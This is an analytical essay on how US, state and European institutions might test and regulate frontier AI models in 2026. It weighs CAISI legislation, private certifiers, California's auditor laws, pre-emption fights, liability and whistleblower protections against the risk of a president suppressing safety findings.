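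British ministers have also had less temptation to interfere. Most of the models their institute tests belong to American companies, so an unfavourable report doesn't usually threaten a national champion or a friend of the prime minister. No British government has yet had to choose between its testers and a company it badly wanted to please. With only two countries to compare, it is hard to tell how much of Britain's good record is due to its institutions and how much to this lack of temptation.

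The British institute is vulnerable because it can test American models only if their makers agree and the US government doesn't object. As Anthropic described them, the June controls required a licence before any foreign national, including a British tester, could use Mythos or Fable.

### Putting CAISI into law

Members of both parties want to give CAISI a legal basis. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill by California Republican Jay Obernolte that would rename CAISI again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Transformer argues that a statute would help protect CAISI from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish.

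The second claim is easier to accept than the first. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text that members considered, would have changed surprisingly little about the events of 2026.

| Event or risk | Effect of the bill |
|---|---|
| The White House removes a director after four days | None. The commerce secretary appoints the director, who has no fixed term |
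| Officials stop public reports | Little. The director "may" publish evaluations but need not |
| Officials ignore CAISI when they restrict a model | Some. The director must have a place in White House discussions of AI policy |
| CAISI has too little money | Some. The bill authorises $20 million a year, which Congress must still appropriate |
| Staff report informally to the White House | None. The director may already send advice there directly |
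| A president closes CAISI | Strong, because he would need Congress, but the law expires after five years |

The bill therefore protects CAISI mainly against lapse. It does little to prevent distortion, because a director who chooses what to publish, and whom the secretary can dismiss at any time, will hesitate to publish embarrassing findings. A duty to release a summary of every evaluation within, say, 90 days would be stronger. The director could still withhold dangerous details, but would have to justify doing so to Congress. The director might also be easier to protect from dismissal than the head of a licensing agency, since *Trump v. Slaughter* left some room for offices that only investigate.

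One of its clauses would bar federal, state and local governments from using information that a company gives CAISI to regulate the company's related activities. This would make companies more willing to lend their models, and would stop a president from using CAISI's files against them. But it would also restrict an honest regulator. If documents Larkfield gave CAISI showed that its model could design a pathogen, officials would have to establish the danger some other way before acting on it. Companies could also keep the information they provided out of any public report.

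Obernolte himself called $20 million insufficient. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody knew the right figure. A House rule would have been an obstacle anyway, since it bars a bill from authorising more than the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which was $20 million here. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit of 15 specially paid technical experts.

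The Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would give the testers more power. It would move CAISI out of NIST and have it license private organisations to audit frontier developers, which is close to the regulatory market that Clark and Hadfield proposed in 2019. Under the draft, developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations.

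A bill introduced on 10 November by Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would go further by making reviews compulsory. A company could generally release a powerful model only after carrying out the reviewers' recommendations. However, the reviewers would work for the NSA, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA has more money and better security than CAISI, but it seldom publishes anything, and the president can dismiss its director at will. The bill also lets a company release its model if the review takes more than 60 days, so the president's appointees could let a friend's model through by delaying the review.

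According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), none of the Science Committee's AI bills had reached the House floor by 17 September, when Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. Any that Congress has not passed by early January will expire and have to be reintroduced. By then Democrats will control both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They could pass a stricter bill if they had the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed it and every member voted, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. The committee's unanimous vote suggests that many Republicans support CAISI, but they have not yet had to vote for it against the president.

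## Designs that rely less on one government

A president who can dismiss the head of CAISI could also dismiss the head of a licensing agency or a chip registry. Some designs therefore hand part of the work to private certifiers, to American states and foreign regulators, or to courts, employees and the public. Each design still needs some government to act, but the task may be smaller and may fall to a government the president doesn't control.

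### Private regulators with a public licence

The regulatory market that Clark and Hadfield proposed in 2019 would leave most of the checking to licensed private regulators. Clark and Hadfield expected these regulators to develop new methods, some using AI, for checking models. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) quotes a later version of their argument, in which companies can switch regulators.

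Competition could also reward the regulator that asks the fewest questions. The government has to prevent this by measuring results and withdrawing licences from regulators that do badly, but results are a poor guide when disasters are rare. Suppose that companies under a strict regulator have a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster each year, and companies under a lax one have a 2% chance. The probability that neither group causes one in five years is

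0.995⁵ × 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.88

so officials will probably see two perfect records. To tell the regulators apart, they would have to examine the tests themselves, which takes much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to save.

Ball's own scheme is voluntary. A government commission licenses private bodies, which write safety standards and audit developers once a year. A developer that meets the standards gets protection from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. The protection doesn't cover reckless or deceitful developers, or harm from a company's own use of a model, such as when a model escapes during testing. If a private body ignores violations, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer that body certified loses protection. Ball hopes this will keep companies away from lenient certifiers, because one client's disaster would expose all the others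 to lawsuits.

He preferred this to a central regulator partly because he expected doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies to lobby such a regulator to hold back AI that competes with them. He also thought agencies adopt technology slowly and Congress underfunds even agencies with bipartisan support, such as BIS, the export control office. He would not give the commission broad power to write rules, in order to limit political interference.

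That might not be enough in a federal version. The commission would include officials such as the director of NIST and the president's science adviser, and Congress and the president would appoint the other members. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss most of them, and the Supreme Court has not let Congress itself appoint law enforcement officials since 1976. A president could have the commission revoke the licence of the body that certified a company he disliked. The company could still sell its models, so this threat is milder than one from a licensing office. It would be worse if the commission licensed a certifier that approved everything, because the president's friends would then be immune from many lawsuits.

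*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) supports private governance in principle but points out that both schemes need a highly competent government office to supervise the private regulators.

### California's auditors

California nearly adopted the bargain Ball describes. The first version of SB 813 would have let the state attorney general choose private certifiers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A company with a certified model would have had a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The attorney general could not have changed a certifier's plans, and each certifier would have audited its own independence.

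Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of organisations would qualify. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his framework. Fathom may well have been one of the few qualified candidates, but its position as both sponsor and would-be certifier shows why the office that chooses certifiers needs its own experts.

The committee objected in its analysis that immunity weakens a company's reason to be careful and makes injured people bear losses they didn't cause. Legislators then weakened the legal protection twice. By May 2025, a certificate created only a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Governor Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026. Under the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB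 813* (2026), audits are voluntary, and an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

A state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" and write procedures for suspending them, for example over conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. A companion law, AB 1405, requires all auditors who check AI systems for compliance with state law to register by 2029. They must keep their reports for ten years and may not evaluate their own earlier work (Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, feared a separate Californian regime (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)).

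The laws specify who may audit but give companies little reason to ask for an audit. Nine days after signing them, Newsom brought several deadlines forward and asked for expert advice on stronger measures, including verifiers stationed inside frontier AI companies and a government-verified "kill switch" for their models. A governor could abuse such a switch, just as one could abuse rules built into chips.

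Companies will also pay their auditors. SB 813 forbids fees that depend on the result, but auditors still have an incentive to please the companies that decide whether to rehire them. Legislators in Utah are considering how to deal with this conflict (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

One remedy with good evidence behind it is to change how auditors are chosen, paid and checked. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with factory pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment published in 2013. Factories there usually chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. For some factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories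 polluted less. AI auditors could work in the same way, though a public body would have to run the random draw and the rechecks. A draw is fairly easy to hold in public, so even a distrusted government might manage that part.

### States and Europe as backups

A president who controls the federal regulator doesn't control state regulators. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires certain frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois legislators passed an audit law for frontier AI in 2026.

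Winter and Bullock observe that California's and New York's laws mostly require companies to produce documents they were already publishing voluntarily. They also think that states generally lack the capacity to securely handle more detailed, confidential reports. A state attorney general can therefore find out whether Larkfield published a safety framework much more easily than whether its model is safe.

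The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents about a general-purpose model, test it, and restrict its availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $40 billion, the maximum is $1.2 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

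Europe is still vulnerable to American pressure. In August 2025 Trump threatened countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies with tariffs and limits on chip exports. The Commission might therefore hesitate to withdraw a model from the European market if its maker had the president's support.

Some invented numbers show how much several weak backups can add. If California, New York and the EU each have a 40% chance of acting against a danger that Washington ignores, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is

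1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78

or about 78%. But they can act only if they hear about the danger. If it stays secret half the time, the figure falls to 39%, and a federal law that disabled the two states would reduce it to 20%.

The states' decisions also depend on party politics. Democrats won six more governorships in November 2026 and took over attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, according to Lau and colleagues. These officials will have more reason than the president's allies to pursue a case that embarrasses him, but some may pursue a weak case for the same reason.

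### Federal attempts to override the states

Federal pre-emption means federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In 2025 supporters of pre-emption tried to pass a ten-year ban on states enforcing almost any AI law, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

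An executive order can't cancel a state law, but federal pressure may have had an effect in Colorado. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the state replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. On 1 July, two days after the Supreme Court gave the president control of the FTC, the agency's two remaining commissioners voted to seek comments on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's old one as pre-empted wherever they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that the FTC has no such power.

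Congress can preempt state AI laws. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who introduced their FRONTIER Act in July. The act covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, hire outside auditors or report incidents. These duties are most of what the state laws contribute. On 19 November, Trahan proposed that stricter state laws should survive, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte.

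The industry's best argument is that companies need one set of rules. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, cited laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the information they can use to do it. His association estimates that pre-emption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that would be tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions.

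Winter and Bullock agree that uniform federal rules would be better than fifty different sets, but they want Congress to replace state duties one at a time, as it creates federal equivalents. They argue that if Congress broadly banned state rules, it would probably neither repeal the ban nor soon replace it, since it passed only 27 laws in 2023.

If a federal law copied SB 53 exactly but only the federal government could enforce it, a president could ignore violations that a state attorney general would have pursued. Congress could avoid this by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal law too, as it does for children's online privacy.

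Creating a federal AI agency could also endanger the state laws that serve as backups. Winter and Bullock point out that an agency with authority to regulate AI would automatically gain some power to pre-empt state laws by regulation. They count this as an advantage over a blanket ban, but a president who captured the agency could use that power to override those laws.

The states may voluntarily give up the most important part of their role. On 22 November the National Governors Association proposed that Washington oversee AI risks of national and international scope while states govern uses in fields they already regulate (PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). Doug Fiefia, the Republican sponsor of Utah's AI safety bill, would also leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. This division is sensible under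 a reliable president, but if the president were captured, nobody else in the country would be responsible for the models most likely to kill thousands of people.

### Lawsuits, disclosure and whistleblowers

Someone who suffers harm can sue without any official's permission. Suing can force a company to hand over internal documents, which sometimes reveal what a regulator missed or concealed. A lawsuit needs only a working court, usually one run by the state.

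Ball accepts liability for most accidents but opposes it for users' misuse of frontier models. Nobody can sue a telephone company because a fraudster used a telephone, and he expects AI to become just as basic. Lawyers would also pursue the richest company in the chain, even if a smaller one had caused the harm. Randomly chosen jurors with no particular expertise would be setting the country's first AI safety standards. Victims receive only about half of the compensation American courts award in such cases, and most of the rest goes to lawyers and administration.

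The comparison with telephones is convincing for ordinary fraud, but less so if only one company's model can help a novice make a virus, because the company could have tested for that before release. Winter and Bullock think the prospect of lawsuits is one of the main reasons AI companies are careful, though they doubt that current law sets the incentives correctly.

Liability is weakest for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. A safeguard that costs $2 billion and removes a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster is worth $10 billion to the public. But a developer with $100 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so the safeguard is worth only about $1 billion to its shareholders, who would save money by doing without it.

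Disclosure and whistleblower rules can work before anyone is hurt. When a company has to publish its safety framework, academics and competitors can read it and object, and employees know what it leaves out. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but only those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" such risks, as Winter and Bullock explain. Other employees in California are protected when they report a breach of the law, but releasing a dangerous model may not be illegal.

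They support a bill by Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, that would protect employees who report serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law. They want a designated federal agency to receive the reports securely. If the president controls that agency, employees need another place to report, such as a state attorney general or a committee of Congress.

### When the president wants a danger ignored

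Suppose Larkfield plans to release its next model in three weeks. Federal testers find that the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Larkfield's chief executive is a friend of the president, and the White House tells the regulator to drop the matter.

A court probably won't make the regulator act, because the Supreme Court held in 1985 that judges should generally not review an agency's refusal to enforce a law. One of the testers could go to Congress, since federal law protects civil servants who report a serious danger to public health. But the president can dismiss the head of the office that investigates retaliation against whistleblowers, as Trump did in February 2025. The tester could also go to prison for publishing classified results.

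A member of Larkfield's safety team can speak more freely because SB 53 protects her if she tells California's attorney general, who can then warn the public. If Larkfield's published framework promised not to release such a model, the attorney general can also seek a fine of up to $1 million for breaking the promise, though Larkfield may decide that the launch is worth more than the fine.

| Design | Warning before release | Penalty | Halt |
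|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | Likely, if the private regulator tests well | Loss of its regulator | Until Larkfield finds another, which the president's officials could license |
| Ball's certificates | Possible | Loss of protection from lawsuits | No |
| California's auditors | Only if Larkfield hired one | Weaker defence in court | No |
| State disclosure laws | Possible, especially with a whistleblower | Up to a few million dollars | No |
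| EU enforcement | Possible | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover | In Europe only |
| Lawsuits | Unlikely | Potentially very large, after the harm | Only if a judge grants an emergency order |

Europe's power to withdraw the model would do little good here, because a criminal could still use the model in Ohio and the virus could reach Paris. An emergency order from an American judge would help more, but a state attorney general would have to justify it within three weeks, without the federal test results or a statute that clearly forbids the release.

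New York's legislature passed such a bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have forbidden companies to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that removed the prohibition. The prohibition could have given a state court clear grounds to stop Larkfield in one of its largest markets.

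### Build capacity and hold powers back

Winter and Bullock want to postpone most such powers. They assume that AI might transform the economy within ten years, that nobody knows which rules it will need, and that competent institutions take years to build. They therefore want governments to collect information, protect whistleblowers, test models, improve security at AI companies and hire more experts than they currently need. Governments could then regulate quickly if a serious danger appeared. Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit on this, because they think even a 5% chance of helping would justify the money.

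Because they worry about government abuse, they left out any expansion of emergency laws such as the Defense Production Act, citing the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. They also want to ban officials from using AI systems that would carry out illegal orders. Their main defence is that many useful measures, such as safety testing, do much more to help a government protect its citizens than to help it threaten them.

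That is broadly right, but whoever holds office when the danger appears will take up the powers held back until then. Legislatures tend to write broad laws in an emergency. Congress passed the Patriot Act, the law behind the NSA's secret collection of phone records, about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. A president may also act without waiting for a new law, as happened with the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models.

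The proposed safeguard against overzealous regulators is oversight by Congress and the White House. This would restrain an agency that exceeded its instructions, but it would not help if the White House itself gave the wrong instructions.

### Write the powers and limits into law

Another strategy is to set out in law, in advance, what officials may do, on what evidence and for how long. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants Congress to require incident reports, write liability rules and let the government halt models that pose catastrophic risks. Such a statute could also guarantee the written reasons and quick appeal that Anthropic lacked in June. Supporters of a statute for CAISI make a similar argument about testing.

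A law does little if the executive refuses to enforce it. In 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. Three days later, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he kept extending the delay until the owner completed a deal in January 2026. Congress could make an AI law harder to suspend in this way by letting states or injured people enforce it too.

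Detailed statutes also go out of date. SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models the law covers so that it could update the definition quickly. But a captured agency could use that power to exempt companies it favors. One compromise is to let the agency add models under published criteria but require the legislature's consent to remove any.

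### Give the state less to misuse

Buterin and Tabarrok would rather rely on vaccines, secure software and other defences than on a powerful regulator, and Ball's voluntary certificates reflect some of the same distrust. If Congress never creates a licensing office, a president can't use one, but the administration took Anthropic's models offline without such an office. Congress could greatly reduce the potential for misuse only by narrowing the government's existing export and emergency powers, which the government also needs against foreign armies.

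A weak state also leaves companies to restrain each other. Winter and Bullock give the example of a group of AI companies that agree on good safety rules, perhaps better than any a government would write. If one company then leaves because billions of dollars are at stake, the others can't force it to comply. Better vaccines would still help if that company released a dangerous model, but developing them before there is a paying market takes public money, usually from a national government.
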